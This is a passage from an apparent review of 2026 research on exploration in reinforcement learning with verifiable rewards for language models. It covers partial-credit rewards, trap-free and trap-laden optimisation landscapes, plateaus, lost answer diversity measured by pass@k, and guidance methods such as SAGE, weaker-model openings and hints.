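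Partial credit can work better than all-or-nothing rewards. In some further tests with one easy and one hard constraint, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where all-or-nothing rewards failed. A fully correct answer also satisfies the easy constraint, so progress on one may carry over to the other. If fully correct answers are so rare that the model never samples one, it learns nothing from all-or-nothing rewards. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

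The theory was less successful at predicting which reward model (a network that predicts people's ratings) would train a language model best. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They changed the usual accuracy score to ignore ranking mistakes if the worse answers still score below the language model's current average. The new score usually predicted improvement better than the usual one, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

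### A landscape without inferior peaks

*RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, September 2026) reports a more optimistic result. In its task, a policy receives a sequence of symbols and has to combine them one by one according to a multiplication table. In the simplest version, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the policy has to determine whether the number of ones is odd. It produces one symbol at each step, but the reward depends only on the last one and is 1 if that symbol is correct.

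The policy is a table whose output depends on the current input symbol, the policy's previous output and the step number. Rubin and Ringel proved that if all input sequences are equally likely, one can turn any such policy into a perfect one by changing one entry at a time without lowering the success rate at any step. The task therefore has no suboptimal local maximum where a learner could get stuck.

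The proof considers steps where two different intermediate results produce the same symbol, so that later steps can't distinguish them. The number of symbols equals the number of possible results, so if two results share a symbol, another symbol is unused. The entries that respond to the unused symbol have no effect yet, so one can set them to the best continuation without reducing performance, and then assign the unused symbol to one of the two results.

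As on the ladder, a policy-gradient learner can't prepare entries that its policy never uses. So the learner may stay trapped even though the theorem shows that a way out exists.

The result doesn't contradict the stalling that Shang and colleagues found. The single-prompt task also has no inferior local maximum, because moving probability from a mediocre answer to the best one always raises the average reward, yet learning still stalls there.

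### Counting every trap

Traps appeared when Rubin and Ringel changed the inputs so that each symbol repeated the previous one 90% of the time. For the version with zeros and ones, they could check every possible policy. They called a policy a local maximum if no change to a single entry raised its success rate. A local maximum counted as a trap only if changing entries one at a time, while keeping the success rate the same, could never lead to a policy that one more change would improve.

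The last column in the table below follows from their formula for the number of perfect policies, which doubles with each extra symbol.

| Sequence length | Policies | Local maxima | Traps | Maxima with a free exit | Perfect policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 648 | 8 | 98.8% | 8 |
| 5 | 262,144 | 14,656 | 32 | 99.8% | 16 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 141,280 | 160 | 99.9% | 32 |
| 7 | 67 million | 3,622,336 | 576 | 99.98% | 64 |
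| 8 | 1.1 billion | 35,307,392 | 2,432 | 99.993% | 128 |

At length 8, over 99.99% of the local maxima had a free exit, but about one in eight runs of a random local search still ended in a trap. The percentage is misleading because a search moves on from any maximum with a free exit and stops only at a perfect policy or a trap, and there are 19 times as many traps as perfect policies.

The trapped policies use shortcuts that ignore one or two input symbols. Guessing that an ignored symbol equals its neighbor is right 90% of the time, so policies that ignore one symbol succeed 90% of the time and those that ignore two succeed 82% of the time. Leaving such a policy would require a temporary loss of 2.6 to 4 percentage points. The checker rewards only correct answers, but a policy that is right on 90% of inputs still has a positive return, lower than that of the best policy, so these are traps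 in the strict sense.

Traps also appeared when the policy had to use the same table at every step, even with all inputs equally likely, because improving an entry for one step can make another step worse. Rubin and Ringel tested this with five symbols and a table of 4,525 entries. This allows far too many policies to enumerate, so they examined the endpoints of 12 search runs, which had success rates from 83% to 98%. From each endpoint, they followed all changes that left the success rate the same, and tested every change to a single entry in each policy they reached. Ten endpoints were certified as traps, and the other two had too many equally successful policies to check completely.

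This result is relevant to language models because they also share parameters across steps. But a neural network can change many outputs at once, so a trap for a learner that changes one entry at a time won't necessarily trap the network.

### Plateaus and noisy gradients

A learner can also fail on a task that has no traps. Rubin and Ringel compared their random search with exact reinforcement-learning updates on tasks with separate tables for each step and uncorrelated inputs. The search found a perfect policy in all 268 runs. The exact updates succeeded in all 100 runs with zeros and ones, but in only 40 of the 168 runs on the other tasks.

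The likely cause of these failures is plateaus, where many policies have the same success rate. The search moves freely among these policies, while the exact updates divide the probability evenly between equally good actions and then stop. Sampling noise can't explain the failures, because the updates used exact gradients. Randomly resetting 2% of the table entries every 10 iterations for part of the training raised the number of perfect runs from 17 to 59 out of 60 on one task and from 23 to 60 on another. On the task with the longest view of the input, resets raised the average success rate from 76% to 94%, but no run became perfect.

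Noisy gradients are a separate problem, because larger samples help with noise but not with a trap or a plateau where the true gradient is zero. Rubin and Ringel reduced the noise for a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, by starting with short sequences and lengthening them as accuracy improved.

With entropy bonuses of weight 0.1 or less, every run performed at chance level on sequences of length 8. With a weight of 0.3, five of eight runs on one five-symbol task and three of eight on another exceeded 95% accuracy. That weight is 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect that it would damage a pretrained model.

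### Lost diversity

Most other 2026 work on exploration in language models deals with lost diversity. A model may be able to solve a problem in several ways and stop using some of them during training. If all of these ways earn the same reward, losing some doesn't lower the model's return on that problem, so the loss isn't a trap.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) showed in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that sampling alone can cause the loss of diversity. They simulated a policy with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct answers with equal rewards. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that its expected number of samples per update fell below one. Only 2.6% of these runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The loss occurs because the learner increasingly favors whichever correct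 answers it happens to sample. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't cause it, since the optimum under that penalty keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

Researchers usually measure the loss by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of math problems before and after training with GRPO. Training raised pass@1 from 27.8% to 38.3% but lowered pass@128 from 72.2% to 67.8%. The model became more reliable on many problems but no longer solved some that it had occasionally solved before.

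As a remedy, Li and colleagues store varied correct answers from the starting model and train on them again when the model becomes less likely to produce them. On a model with half a billion parameters, this raised average pass@8 from 45.4% with GRPO to 46.9%, and pass@1 hardly changed.

### Reshaped anchors, weaker models and hints

Three methods from 2026 try to guide a language model towards answers it would rarely write by itself. One reshapes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, another has a weaker model begin the answer, and the third adds a hint to the prompt. All three were tested on math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, so the results concern rare correct answers and lost diversity. They don't show whether guidance can move a model past answers that earn only partial credit.

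| Method | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaped penalty (SAGE) | pass@1 | 22.7% | 26.6% | 28.4% |
| | pass@256 | 70.8% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Weaker model | pass@1 | 27.8% | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| | pass@128 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Strategy hints | pass@1 | 40.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The methods used different models and problems, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

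SAGE keeps the penalty but multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a guide function q. This has the same effect as adding β log q to the reward. In the most successful version, q rises above 1 at points where the model is very uncertain about the next token, since the solution may branch there. Because q depends on the model's own uncertainty, it is closer to an entropy bonus than to outside guidance.

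Lee and colleagues ran SAGE five times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It improved pass@1 over GRPO by an average of 1.8 percentage points, while results on individual problem sets varied by 3 to 6 points between runs. Removing the penalty raised the reward during training but lowered both test scores. On a second model, SAGE improved pass@1 by only 0.3 points over GRPO, and pass@64 stayed slightly below its value before training.

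Shen and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from a different family, write solutions in advance. They added the first steps of these solutions to 20% of the training prompts, so that Qwen2.5-7B had to finish the weaker model's solutions. Pass@128 recovered about two thirds of what it had lost under GRPO.

The weaker model's openings helped even though most gave no real guidance or were misleading, according to another language model that graded samples of them. Openings from Qwen2.5-7B itself gave better guidance but raised pass@128 to only 68.8%. An unfamiliar opening seems to help in the same way as starting episodes in different states.

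In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote two short hints for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without having to solve it. During training, each answer had an even chance of being written with one of the hints or with none. A correction term then raised the probability of the successful answers given the prompt without a hint, because the model has to work without hints later.

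The method also changes the advantage so that it can give more credit for success with a hint that rarely works. The advantage becomes the answer's reward minus the average reward for its hint, plus λ times that average minus the whole group's average. Suppose one hint leads to three correct answers out of four and another to one out of four. With λ = 0.5, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.375 with the first hint and 0.625 with the second, before normalization. With λ = 1, both get 0.5, as in GRPO.

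With eight answers per problem, the hints worked about as well as GRPO with 32 answers, which reached 48.7%, but used about a fifth of the tokens and a third of the computation. The fairest comparison on computation is GRPO with eight answers, which scored 3.5 points lower than the hints but used about 30% less. Sampling more answers didn't always help, since GRPO with 64 answers fell to 45.1%. Random hints worked better than the highest-ranked ones, which suggests that variety mattered more than finding the single best hint.
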